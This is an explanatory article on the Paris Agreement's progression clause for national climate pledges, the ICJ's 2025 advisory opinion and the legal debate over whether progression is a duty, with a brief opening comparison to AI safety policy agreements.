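# Rules that each new national pledge must go further than the last: the Paris Agreement record and the case of AI safety policy

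## How Paris pledges are renewed and what the progression clause says

The Paris Agreement is the main international treaty on climate change. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016. Its aim is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party (a state, or the European Union, bound by the treaty) writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and replaces it every five years. The treaty itself sets no national emission limits. This arrangement, in which states choose their own commitments, report on them and submit to review, is called pledge and review.

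On those terms alone, a state could keep making weak pledges. Article 4.3 of the treaty addresses this with a clause under which each new NDC is to go further than the one it replaces. This is usually called progression, and commentators often call the mechanism a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is legally binding. Its effects are also debated, since a state that knows it can only raise its pledges has a reason to start low.

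People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence look at this clause because they face a similar bargaining problem. Governments compete over AI, differ on how dangerous it is, and may never agree on a single safety standard. A progression rule avoids much of that negotiation because it compares each state's new policy with its own last one. It also has some appeal because nobody can say today what level of protection will be right in five years. Its obvious weakness is that AI safety policy has no common unit of measurement, whereas analysts can, with some work, convert most climate pledges into tonnes of greenhouse gas.

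### The five-year cycle

A party first prepares an NDC and sends it to the secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of 1992. The secretariat keeps the pledges in a public registry. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* says each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs that it intends to achieve. Each party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its NDCs, but it is not required to hit the target.

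The Oxford lawyer Lavanya Rajamani writes in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that the rules require each party to explain, when it submits its pledge, how it considers its NDC fair and ambitious and how it has addressed Article 4.3. The government that writes the pledge therefore also makes the case that it is a progression.

Every two years a party submits a transparency report with an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Technical experts check the report for consistency and clarity, but the rules forbid them to review whether an NDC is adequate. The parties then consider each other's progress in a joint session. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), written for the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, recorded 140 first reports and 112 expert reviews, with the next reports due on 31 December 2026. The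 conference never adopted that draft, for reasons unrelated to these figures. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance.

An expert committee also oversees compliance but cannot punish parties. It can take up the case of a party that has failed to submit an NDC, and Rajamani reports that it had done so for 171 parties by April 2025. It has no authority to address what an NDC contains.

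The global stocktake is a review every five years of how far all the parties together have come towards the treaty's goals. The first ended in 2023. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) reports that the second opened in Antalya on 18 November 2026. The treaty's timetable puts its end in 2028, two years before the next NDCs. Its outcome "shall inform" those pledges, though only "in a nationally determined manner". The stocktake covers only collective progress, so it can establish that the world's pledges add up to too little without establishing whose pledge is too small. Rajamani notes that, of the parties behind 64 NDCs from 2024 and 2025, 88% indicated that the first stocktake had informed their pledge and 80% specified how.

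Parties have now been through three rounds of pledges. Most submitted "intended" contributions before the Paris conference, and these automatically became their first NDCs unless they sent in different ones (Gabbatiss, 2021, *Which countries met the UN's 2020 deadline to raise 'climate ambition'?*). In the second round, parties whose first target ended in 2025 had to produce one for 2030, while those that already had a 2030 target had only to "communicate or update" it. Few met the deadline at the end of 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but most had submitted a second-round pledge by September 2023 (UNFCCC, 2023, *2023 NDC Synthesis Report*). In the third round, the vast majority of new pledges set targets for 2035, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

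| Round | Usual target year | Parties that submitted | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 2025 or 2030 | 190 (as of January 2021) | Gabbatiss |
| 2020–22 | 2030 | 45 by the end of 2020 | Gabbatiss |
| | | 180 by September 2023 | UNFCCC |
| 2024–26 | 2035 | 167 by 18 November 2026 | UNFCCC |

The EU and its 27 member states share one pledge, which counts once in the figure of 45 and once for every member in the figure of 180.

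### The words of Article 4.3

Under Article 4.3, each party's successive NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the one that is "then current". It is also meant to show the party's "highest possible ambition". The article also refers to the party's "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and its national circumstances.

"Successive" means that the comparison starts with the second pledge, since a first NDC has no earlier one to improve on. In 2020, it was unclear whether a party that resubmitted the same 2030 target had submitted a successive NDC that failed to progress or had merely confirmed the old one. Gabbatiss found that the text could be read the second way. Niklas Höhne of Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates national climate targets, told him there was a legal dispute about what the rules allowed.

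Lawyers argue over the word "will" in the progression clause. In treaty drafting, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation, while "will" can express a duty, an expectation or a forecast. Rajamani counts eleven paragraphs of Article 4 with "shall" and three with "will". The two uses of "will" outside the progression clause are forecasts, one of them that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. The International Court of Justice nevertheless read the word as prescriptive in an advisory opinion of July 2025. The phrase was not a last-minute mistake, since UNFCCC's *Draft Agreement 9 Dec 2015* (2015), from three days before adoption, already referred to efforts that "will represent a progression". In the same draft, one option for the duty to prepare pledges still had "shall" in square brackets, which negotiators used to mark wording they had not agreed.

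The treaty does not define "progression" or set a unit for measuring it. A government might claim progression by raising its percentage target, or by applying the same percentage to more gases and sectors. There is some support for counting wider coverage in Article 4.4, under which developing countries "are encouraged to move over time" towards targets for the whole economy.

"Then current" means that a new pledge is compared with the one in force when it is submitted. If a party has tightened its NDC in mid-cycle, the new pledge must go further than the tighter version. But a weakened pledge also sets a lower standard for the next one. If a country pledges a 40% cut, replaces it with 35%, and then moves to 37%, the second pledge fails the test but the third passes, even though it is weaker than the first. The test compares only pledges, so it does not take into account how the country's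 emissions changed in the meantime.

"Highest possible ambition" compares a pledge with what the country could do, not with its earlier pledge, so the closing phrase on responsibilities and capabilities matters. That phrase comes from the 1992 convention and means that countries share the problem but are expected to make different amounts of effort, depending on factors such as past emissions and wealth. A poor country's highest possible ambition can therefore be a much smaller cut than a rich country's. It is less clear whether the phrase also softens progression. Part of the December 2015 draft tied it directly to progression, but the adopted sentence puts it after both standards. Rajamani reads it as a third, separate expectation.

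Under Article 3, "the efforts of all Parties will represent a progression over time", and these efforts include adaptation, finance, technology and reporting as well as emission cuts. This is broader than Article 4.3 but also looser, because "over time" does not specify which pledges are to be compared. Article 3 also recognises that developing countries need support. Article 4.11 covers the years between rounds, when a party is free to change its NDC whenever it likes "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Whether a party may also weaken its NDC is disputed.

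### No-backsliding, progression and highest possible ambition

Discussions of the ratchet often conflate three rules that differ when stated precisely. Let s(t) be the strength of a country's pledge in round t, with larger numbers for more demanding pledges, and let m(t) be the most the country can do in that round.

- No-backsliding: s(t+1) ≥ s(t). The new pledge may equal the old one but not fall below it.
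- Progression: s(t+1) > s(t). The new pledge must be stronger.
- Highest possible ambition: s(t) = m(t). The pledge must match the country's capacity, whatever it pledged before.

Any pledge that meets the progression rule also meets the no-backsliding rule. The highest possible ambition rule is independent of both. The numbers in the invented cases below are percentage cuts from a fixed past year, all for the same target year.

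| Country's situation | Old pledge | New pledge | Most it can do now | No-backsliding | Progression | Highest possible ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its pledge | 30 | 30 | 45 | passes | fails | fails |
| Adds one point | 30 | 31 | 45 | passes | passes | fails |
| Already at its limit | 40 | 40 | 40 | passes | fails | passes |
| Has lost capacity | 40 | 35 | 35 | fails | fails | passes |

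The progression rule requires little by itself because it sets no minimum step. A country that could cut emissions by 40% but started at 10% and added five points per round would comply every time, yet it would need six more rounds, or thirty years, to reach 40%. Russia's 2020 pledge, for example, moved its target from 25–30% below 1990 levels to 30% below. This was formally a progression, but Gabbatiss points out that Russian emissions were already more than 30% below the 1990 level.

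A country that pledged its maximum last time, so that s(t) = m(t), can satisfy both Paris standards in the next round only if its maximum has grown, so that m(t+1) > m(t). In climate policy, it is often fair to assume that the maximum will grow. Höhne argued in 2020 that renewable energy had become much cheaper than anyone projected five years earlier, so every country could check whether it could do a little more. A war or a long recession could break this assumption and put a country in the last row.

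Progression is also easier to check than highest possible ambition when two pledges use the same unit, because anyone can compare the documents. Checking for highest possible ambition requires an estimate of the highest level possible, m(t), which no document contains and which the government concerned has an incentive to understate.

### Types of target

Pledges rarely use the same unit, because each party chooses the form of its target as well as its level. The meaning of a percentage depends on that form.

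The simplest type of pledge is an absolute cut from a baseline, the level of emissions in a past year. The EU and the UK use 1990. If the baseline is 100 million tonnes, a 40% cut allows 60 million. Even a past figure can change, because statisticians may revise their estimates. If they raise the baseline to 120 million tonnes, the same 40% cut allows 72 million.

Other countries, including Mexico and Vietnam, have promised to cut emissions below the level their governments project without new policies. A country that emits 130 million tonnes today and projects 200 million for 2030 could promise a 20% cut and still emit 160 million, nearly a quarter more than today. The target is even easier to meet if the government's projection is too high. Climate Action Tracker judged Vietnam's 2020 projection so inflated that the country could meet its target with no new policies.

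China and India have based their targets on emissions per unit of GDP. In December 2020 China announced a cut of more than 65% in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP from 2005 levels, up from 60–65% in its earlier pledge. Total emissions under such a target depend on economic growth. An economy that triples in size while its emissions per unit of GDP fall by 65% emits 5% more than at the start (3 × 0.35 = 1.05).

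A pledge can also name the year in which emissions will peak, which was 2026 in Mexico's first NDC. A peak year alone does not specify how high emissions will rise before then or how fast they will fall afterwards.

Targets also divide into unconditional ones, which a country promises to meet alone, and conditional ones, which depend on outside support such as finance. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Muser Press, 2026) reports that an October 2026 UN synthesis of 154 countries' NDCs projected a 6% fall in global emissions by 2035, or 9% if countries also met their conditional targets. Comparing an old unconditional target with a new conditional one can therefore make it look as if a country has progressed when it may not have.

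A common format would make much of this easier, but parties have discussed one for over a decade without agreeing on it. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports on the latest attempt, in Antalya. The EU, the UK, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable. India, the African Group, the Arab Group and others defended each country's right to set its own pledge, and China, speaking for a bloc of like-minded developing countries, saw no need for new features. The chairs proposed continuing the talks in 2027, but several developing countries refused.

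## The view that progression is a legal duty

Since 23 July 2025, it has been harder for governments to argue in law that they can set their own pledges freely, mainly because of the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). In it, fourteen judges of the UN's principal court answered questions from the General Assembly. Some states had argued that the content of an NDC was "self-defined" or a matter for each party's discretion. The judges unanimously disagreed, relying on Article 4.3.

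### How the Court got from submission to content

The Court began with the duty to submit NDCs under Article 4.2. It classed this as an obligation of result, meaning that a party that submits nothing is in breach however hard it tried. Carrying out the pledge at home is an obligation of conduct, so a state that uses all the means at its disposal complies even if it misses the goal.

In paragraph 236 the Court added that the "mere formal preparation" of NDCs was insufficient, because their content also mattered for compliance. It based this on its reading of the 1992 convention, which obliges developed countries to adopt climate policies and, in the Court's view, policies that can achieve the required goal. Rajamani considers this a bit of a stretch, since the 1992 duty concerns the substance of policy and this part of the Paris Agreement's Article 4.2 concerns procedure. The Court's later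 reasoning does not depend on this point.

Article 4.2 does not specify what a pledge must contain. The Court read this omission as neither setting requirements nor granting unlimited discretion. It looked for standards in Article 4.3, which uses the word "will". The judges acknowledged that "shall" is the prescriptive term, but they held that the clause was not "merely hortatory" and read "will" as prescriptive too. Rajamani disputes that reading.

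That passage is not entirely clear, because the Court also wrote there that the word reflected an "expectation". Paragraph 241 removes most of the doubt. The Court wrote there that progression means a party's NDCs "must become more demanding over time". In paragraph 270, where it summarized the treaty, it wrote that they "must be adjusted to be more demanding every five years". The second wording would rule out a round in which a country's pledge became no more demanding, which "over time" might allow.

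The Court then considered "highest possible ambition" and found that parties do not have complete discretion over how ambitious to be. Each NDC must be capable of making "an adequate contribution" to the temperature goal. To show how far current efforts fall short, the Court cited the first global stocktake, where governments agreed that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires global emissions to be 43% below the 2019 level by 2030 and 60% below it by 2035.

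Another argument was that the treaty's rules requiring parties to account for their NDCs in a way that promotes accuracy, completeness and comparability "would be meaningless" if a party could pledge whatever it liked. The Court also pointed to the requirement that each party explain how it has addressed progression and highest possible ambition, which would make little sense if those standards did not apply to it.

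The Court concluded in paragraphs 245 and 249 that countries have limited discretion over the content of their NDCs and that all NDCs, "when taken together", must be capable of achieving the treaty's objectives. It gave no formula for dividing the total among countries, so a collective shortfall does not establish which countries are in breach. The progression requirement avoids this difficulty because it compares each country's pledge with its own previous one, although the Court declined to define precisely what counts as a progression.

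### The treaty's purpose, the 1.5°C goal and the duty to prevent harm

The Court's reading of "will" looks more plausible given how international lawyers interpret treaties. They read a term in good faith, in its context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, so a single verb rarely settles what a provision requires. The Paris Agreement relies on national pledges to limit warming. If parties could repeat weak pledges indefinitely without breaching the treaty, it would have no legal means of reaching its aim.

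The temperature goal was open to argument, because Article 2 includes both 2°C and 1.5°C. The Court found that 1.5°C had become the "agreed primary temperature goal". It relied on the parties' decisions in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, which it treated as later agreements about what the treaty means. Rajamani questions this, because the two decisions also reaffirmed both figures in Article 2. So did the main decision of the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, which came after the opinion. She thinks Judge Tladi made a better argument in his separate declaration, which relied on the treaty's commitment to follow the science.

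This dispute matters much less for progression than for whether a pledge is an adequate contribution. A 1.5°C goal requires faster cuts than a 2°C goal, but a pledge that is no more demanding than the last one fails the progression test under either goal.

The Court also relied on the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. This duty is part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, through general practice accepted as law. An early source is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941 and settled a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes that crossed the border. Some states argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court replied that its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already extended the duty to areas beyond national control, and it applied the duty to the climate system as well. States must therefore take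 care over activities that affect the climate, which the Court expressly said include setting NDCs.

Rajamani accepts much of this part of the argument despite her doubts about "will". She thinks the requirements on content follow naturally when the treaty is read alongside the surrounding law, the latest science and the findings of other international tribunals. A lawyer can therefore reject the Court's reading of "will" and still conclude that the law limits what governments may pledge. But the duty to prevent harm supports ambition more directly than progression, because it concerns whether a state is doing enough now, not whether it is promising more than it did five years ago.

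### The "stringent" standard of due diligence

Due diligence is a legal standard that requires a state's best efforts but not success. The Court held that the standard for preparing NDCs is "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat, and cited the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which had issued its own climate opinion in 2024. Under this standard, each party "has to do its utmost" to ensure its pledge represents its highest possible ambition.

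The Court described what diligence requires mainly under customary law, but it wrote that custom and the treaty inform each other. A state must seek out scientific information and take precautions where the science is uncertain. It must regulate private companies as well as public bodies, and enforce those rules. The standard is stricter when harm is more probable and more serious. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, though cost may limit what it can reasonably expect of a poorer country.

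These elements change over time, and the Court wrote that the standard can become more demanding with new scientific or technological knowledge. It also rises as a country develops and its capacity grows. This gives progression a second legal basis, which does not depend on the word "will". Suppose a country did its utmost in 2020 with a 30% target. If solar power has since become much cheaper and the country richer, the same 30% in 2025 may no longer be its utmost. If the country's capacity has not grown, this second basis does not require a stronger target.

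The standard also varies between countries. In paragraph 247 the Court named historical contributions to cumulative emissions, level of development and national circumstances as relevant factors. Elsewhere it described a spectrum from the most developed states, which have emitted a great deal since the Industrial Revolution and have the means to make wide-ranging cuts, to the least developed, which have small past emissions and little capacity to transform their economies. The Court placed countries that have developed considerably since 1992 in between, some of which now emit a significant share of the world total. A country can move along this spectrum because the Court did not treat "developed" and "developing" as fixed categories.

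A rich country with a long industrial history could therefore satisfy progression with a small improvement on its last pledge and still fall well short of due diligence. The same improvement might be the most that a very poor country can manage. But every state must still use the means it has, and the Court warned that limited capabilities cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

Rajamani points out that the list for NDCs in paragraph 247 omits current emissions and current capabilities, both of which the Court mentioned when it discussed differentiated responsibilities earlier in the opinion. She suggests that the judges may have regarded them as part of "national circumstances". If they did not, the omission would favour large emitters whose emissions are mostly recent.

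The Court added that the elements of due diligence should be "determined objectively". A government's own statement that its pledge is fair and ambitious is therefore evidence, but it is not conclusive.

### Criteria for highest possible ambition

Christina Voigt, a law professor at the University of Oslo, has argued since 2016 that preparing an NDC is an obligation of conduct and that Article 4.3 sets out the diligence it requires. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (2025), she writes that other academics took years to accept this view more broadly, and that the Court has now adopted it. She concludes that a party whose NDC fails these standards commits an internationally wrongful act, a breach for which a state is legally responsible.

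It is hard to say when a pledge is as ambitious as possible. Voigt draws several criteria from her own 2023 work and a 2024 article by the legal scholar Benoit Mayer. Under these criteria, a government should assess every option for cutting emissions in every relevant sector. It should use all its political, legal, financial and institutional capacities when it sets its targets, and match its ambition to its responsibilities and capabilities. It should also plan for the long term and align its NDC with its long-term low-emissions strategy.

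Most of these criteria concern how a government prepared its pledge, which makes them easier to test than the pledge's level. A judge can find that a government never examined transport or agriculture without calculating the largest cut the country could make. A national strategy for net zero emissions by 2050 may imply much lower emissions in 2035 than the NDC allows, and anyone can compare the two documents. But a government could complete a thorough assessment and still choose a modest target, and a court would then have to judge the target itself.

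To do that, it would need a way to weigh wealth and past emissions against each other. Jennifer Bansard, who leads a team at the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, argues that NDCs cannot be assessed until there is a practical way to apply the principle of differentiated responsibilities. The Court named factors but gave them no weights, so two honest experts could reach different figures for the same country.

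Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted to be more specific. In their joint declaration, they read progression and highest possible ambition as requiring NDCs to cover fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies in a way consistent with 1.5°C. They also wrote that states with greater resources must adopt deeper and faster targets for the transition away from fossil fuels. Hailes (2026), in *Fossil fuel abolition in international law and arbitration*, reports that the two judges thought the Court could have been "more forceful" on fossil fuels.

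The joint declaration's reading would change the outcome for some countries. National inventories generally count the emissions from burning fuel in the country that burns it. A coal exporter can therefore open new mines while tightening its emissions target, and its pledge will still appear to have progressed. Under the declaration, that pledge would be deficient unless it also dealt with the mines. But the declaration states the views of only two of the fourteen judges. The full Court said that fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies may involve a state in a wrongful act, but it did not require every NDC to address them.

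### The Inter-American Court on setbacks

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets the human rights treaties of the Americas. On 29 May 2025, two months before the opinion from The Hague, it issued advisory opinion AO-32/25 in response to a request from Chile and Colombia. According to the court's official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), states must refrain from conduct that reverses, delays or curtails the results of measures needed to protect human rights from climate change. Any setback in climate policy that harms human rights must be exceptional, justified by objective criteria, necessary and proportionate.

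This is closer to a no-backsliding rule with an exception than to a progression rule. Repeating an old target is not a setback, and a country that has lost capacity, perhaps through war, could lower its target if it could justify doing so. The ICJ did not set out such an exception for Article 4.3.

The Inter-American Court also called for "enhanced due diligence", which includes ambitious preventive measures and using the best available science. According to a summary by the environmental institute IGSD (2025), the court held that states must adopt enforceable regulatory frameworks that reflect the highest possible ambition. A state that repeated its previous target could therefore comply with the rule on setbacks but still fall short of the required ambition.

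The Inter-American system's rule also covers conduct that the progression rule does not. Article 4.3 compares one NDC with the next, so a government could keep a strong pledge on file while repealing the laws meant to deliver it. Under the Paris Agreement, the objection would be that the government had failed to pursue domestic measures, whereas in the Inter-American system it would have to justify the repeal itself.

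### What the opinions can do, and what courts have done since

An advisory opinion does not bind states. The Court answered general questions of law and said it was not ruling on any particular country, so it found no state in breach and ordered no government to rewrite its NDC. A state that wanted such an order would have to bring a separate case against another state, and the Court could hear it only if both had accepted its jurisdiction. The Paris compliance committee cannot order a rewrite either, since it has no authority over what a pledge contains.

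The opinion is still an authoritative reading of the treaty by the court most likely to decide such a dispute. It also widens the group of possible claimants, because the judges held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole. A country could invoke a breach without proving its own injury, although the remedies open to it would be narrower. National judges can also use the opinion. In February 2026, the legal charity ClientEarth (2026) published notes on how litigants might rely on it, including in cases against governments' overall climate frameworks.

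Courts have so far used the opinion mainly for its finding on 1.5°C. Rajamani describes a January 2026 ruling in which the Hague District Court found that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully, in a case brought by Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The judges held that Dutch climate policy did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and they cited the ICJ in choosing that standard. In August 2025, a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, also quoted the opinion when it required authorities to consider climate impacts in licensing coal-fired power plants. An appeal court overturned that decision, and as of March 2026 the case still awaited a ruling on the merits.

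Neither court asked whether a new NDC went further than the old one, and no court is known to have applied the progression standard itself since July 2025. The duty therefore rests on the ICJ's interpretation alone, and no decided case shows how large a step a country must take or what might excuse it from taking one. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may provide more guidance, since a request for another climate opinion was pending there in August 2026 (IGSD, 2026).

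Governments have also been slow to adopt the Court's reading. Rajamani found in early 2026 that the only recent NDCs to mention the opinion came from small island states, such as the Bahamas, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. The decisions of the Belém conference did not mention it.

### A country that repeats its target

Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2010. In 2020 it pledged to cut emissions to 30% below that level by 2030, and in 2025 it pledged the same cut by 2035. Both pledges allow 70 million tonnes in the target year. Because the second pledge covers a new period, the government cannot easily argue that it has only confirmed its existing NDC.

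The country has met its duty to submit a pledge, but under the Court's reasoning that is not enough. A judge would also ask whether the new pledge is more demanding than the last. On its face it is not, because the emissions limit is the same and the country has given itself five more years to meet it.

The government's best reply would be that the repeated target is more "demanding" because meeting it takes more effort. If the country's emissions without any climate policy would reach 90 million tonnes in 2030 and 100 million in 2035, holding them to 70 million would require a cut of 20 million tonnes in 2030 and 30 million in 2035. The Court's wording does not rule this argument out, but its emphasis on the temperature goal counts against it, since the global path the Court cited falls steeply between those years. The argument would be more convincing from a poor country with a fast-growing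 economy than from a rich one.

It would fail if existing policies were already taking the country to 65 million tonnes by 2035. The new pledge would then require nothing further, and the government would struggle to explain how it had done its utmost. A judge would need evidence on several points to tell these situations apart.

| What the judge must decide | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Which pledge is the standard of comparison? | The dates of both NDCs and any adjustment between rounds |
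| Is the new pledge more demanding? | Revisions to the 2010 figure, the gases and sectors covered, conditions on outside support, and emissions projections with and without existing policies |
| Could the country have done more? | The options its officials examined in each sector, the cost of technology, and the finance available |
| How strict is the standard for this country? | Past emissions, level of development and national circumstances |
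| Did the government prepare the pledge with care? | Its explanation under Article 4.3 and its use of current science and the global stocktake |

A new pledge that repeats the old 30% target may still be an advance if the old pledge covered only carbon dioxide from energy and the new one covers all greenhouse gases across the economy. By contrast, Brazil's and Mexico's 2020 pledges kept the same percentages as before but allowed higher emissions.

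The hardest case is a country that has lost capacity. Suppose a war has destroyed much of its power grid, and 30% is now the most it can achieve. A pledge of 30% reflects its highest possible ambition but is still not a progression. The Court did not say which standard prevails. Paragraph 270 points towards a breach, since it requires a more demanding NDC every five years without any exception. But the Court also tied the preparation of NDCs to due diligence, which depends on a state's actual circumstances. Voigt treats progression as an obligation of due diligence, so on her view a country that has done everything in its power has complied. Her view fits better with the rest of the opinion, because the Court repeatedly described the content of an NDC as a matter of doing one's utmost.

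If a judge did find a breach, the simplest consequence would be that the country would still have to meet its obligation by submitting a stronger pledge. Compensation would be much harder to win. The Court requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage, so a claimant would have to trace some part of its loss to the weakness of one country's NDC.

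## The view that progression is a strong expectation but not an obligation

Rajamani was outside counsel for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the Court's opinion, and she welcomes most of it. But she thinks the judges misread the verb in Article 4.3. On her reading, governments agreed in Paris to expect progression from one another without making it a duty.

### The verbs in Article 4

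Her case rests on a comparison of verbs. Article 4 has nineteen paragraphs, and the drafters used five different auxiliary verbs in them.

| Verb | Paragraphs | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | 11 | a duty | preparing and submitting NDCs |
| should | 3 | a recommendation | drawing up long-term low-emission strategies |
| may | 2 | a permission | strengthening an NDC between rounds |
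| can | 1 | a possibility | adaptation measures that also cut emissions |
| will | 3 | disputed | progression |

Article 4.5 contains both "shall" and "will", so it appears twice in the count.

Rajamani argues that the drafters chose "shall" and "will" deliberately, to fit the commitment they wanted in each provision. Under Article 4.9, each party "shall communicate" an NDC every five years, but under Article 4.3, the NDC "will" represent a progression. The switch is hard to explain if both words create a duty. The other two uses of "will" are plainly predictions, such as the statement that more support "will allow for higher ambition" in developing countries.

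She calls Article 4.3 "predictive with a strong normative expectation", which makes it more than a forecast. On her reading, a government that repeats its old target disappoints the other parties, who can fairly ask why, but it does not break the treaty.

The contrast with "shall" is the stronger part of this argument. The other two predictions are a weak guide to the meaning of Article 4.3 because both follow a form of the words "recognizing that", which negotiators use to record a fact they agree on, while Article 4.3 is a sentence of its own about what each party's pledge will be.

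Daniel Bodansky (2016), an American law professor who helped organise a meeting of legal experts during the Paris negotiations, took a similar view of "will" long before the opinion. He pointed out that a binding treaty can contain recommendations, observations and statements of opinion as well as obligations. He grouped "will" with verbs such as "acknowledge" and "recognize", which express the parties' goals or expectations.

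But a lawyer for either side could quote his article. He also listed, among the treaty's "comparatively strong procedural obligations", the duty to submit an NDC every five years that "will represent a progression", and he cited Article 4.3 as an example of a provision that binds each party individually. Perhaps he meant that submitting the pledge is the duty and progression is what the parties expect of it, but he did not say so.

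### A deliberate compromise

The negotiating history gives the expectation view more support. According to Bodansky, no issue received more attention in Paris than the legal character of NDCs. The EU could not get a duty to achieve them, because the United States, China, India and others had already rejected binding targets like those the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set for developed countries. The EU asked instead for a duty to "implement" them, which the United States considered too similar. The EU and the United States could agree on firm duties to submit pledges and report on them.

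Shortly before the conference, the United States also proposed that the agreement include an expectation that countries' targets would move forward. This proposal does not settle what "will" means, since nearly two hundred governments adopted the text, but at least one main negotiating party had an expectation in mind.

In *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (2016), Susan Biniaz, a lead US climate negotiator for decades, collected examples from her own experience of how negotiators get past such disagreements, including wording that is a compromise between opposing views. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* mentions another of her examples, choosing verbs that avoid creating legal commitments.

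In September 2025 she and Bodansky published a response to the Court, asking in the title whether the opinion throws a wrench into the "negotiator's toolbox". Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, quote their concern that the opinion may have "unintended chilling effects" on climate diplomacy. Governments that wanted a duty and governments that refused one could accept the same sentence because it used a word like "will". If a court later picks one of the two meanings, the governments that relied on the other lose what they bargained for and have good reason to refuse ambiguous wording next time.

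Supporters of the Court can accept that the ambiguity was intentional. Le Moli, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement*, writes that negotiators deliberately left room for many readings, and she praises the Court for choosing the one that best serves the treaty's goals in good faith. The dispute is therefore about how judges should treat a deliberate ambiguity. Le Moli's answer fits the usual rule that lawyers read a treaty in light of its purpose. But the Paris Agreement was also meant to bring in countries that had refused binding targets, and a reading that some of them would probably have rejected in 2015 serves that purpose badly.

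Lang and Koecke reply to the critics that courts should not have to stay silent on the most urgent problem of our time, and that the Court carefully avoided ruling on particular states. *A tool for turbulent times*, from the German development research institute IDOS, describes the opinion as a supplement to diplomacy, not a substitute for it. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the Court overreached, but they do not address the choice of verb.

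Large emitters also defended national discretion before the Court. In a written statement of March 2024, which Rajamani quotes, China called nationally determined action "the principal approach of addressing climate change". The United States argued in its own statement that an approach adopted by almost every state should count as reasonable, and that nationally determined pledges were such an approach. This argument supports letting countries set their own pledges more than it supports any particular pledge, which may still be too weak.

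According to Lang and Koecke, the United States, Japan and Russia also argued that the climate treaties displaced other rules of international law. If the Court had agreed, the customary duty to prevent harm could not have made up for a non-binding Article 4.3. The Court found no conflict between the treaties and the other rules, and rejected the argument.

### What the Paris bodies may examine

The parties wrote rules that stop each of the treaty's own bodies from checking whether a new pledge goes further than the last. One might expect them to have allowed such a check if they had meant progression to be a duty.

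The compliance committee has no enforcement branch, unlike its predecessor under the Kyoto Protocol. It can open a case on its own initiative only over a few procedural duties, which Rajamani lists. A party must submit an NDC, supply its emissions inventory and the information needed to track progress, and take part in the joint session where parties consider each other's progress. Developed countries must also report on the climate finance they plan to provide.

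Under the rules, nothing in the committee's work may change the legal character of the treaty's provisions. Because the committee cannot consider the content of a pledge, it can open a case against a country that submits a very ambitious NDC a year late, but not against one that submits on time an NDC weaker than its last.

Under mandatory rules, the technical experts who review transparency reports "shall not" make political judgments or review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of an NDC. They might ask how a government calculated its baseline, but they cannot say that the resulting target is too low. In the joint session that follows, governments may discuss only how a party is implementing and achieving its NDC.

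The rules require most information only "as applicable" to the type of pledge, so a government can also change some of what it must disclose by choosing a different type of target. Rajamani reports that she and her colleagues, in an earlier review of how governments explain the fairness of their pledges, found governments using objective indicators in self-serving ways.

The restrictions on the committee are good evidence that governments did not want anyone assessing their pledges, but weaker evidence that they thought Article 4.3 left them free to repeat those pledges. Weak oversight is common in international law and does not cancel a duty. Article 4.2, for example, provides that parties "shall pursue" domestic measures to cut emissions, and the committee cannot open a case about that on its own initiative either.

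### The response at COP30 and COP31

The first annual climate conference after the opinion was COP30 in Belém, in November 2025. Its decisions did not mention the opinion and used mild language about pledges. The main decision "encourages" parties to align their NDCs with global net zero emissions by or around mid-century. Another, in UNFCCC's record of the session, repeats that the global stocktake informs parties "in a nationally determined manner". Rajamani thinks the main decision could amount to a rejection of the Court's reading of the 1.5°C goal or, at best, "studied indifference". Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, found that concrete policy advances since the opinion had been limited.

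But these conferences decide by consensus, so a few objectors can keep out a reference that most governments want. The General Assembly's request for the opinion had 132 co-sponsors, and the omission in Belém does not show their considered view of Article 4.3.

The *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026), from the Presidency of COP31 in Antalya, records requests for a "non-prescriptive" text that would give "policy direction not instruction". It also records a call for NDCs aligned with 1.5°C, but does not name or count the countries on either side.

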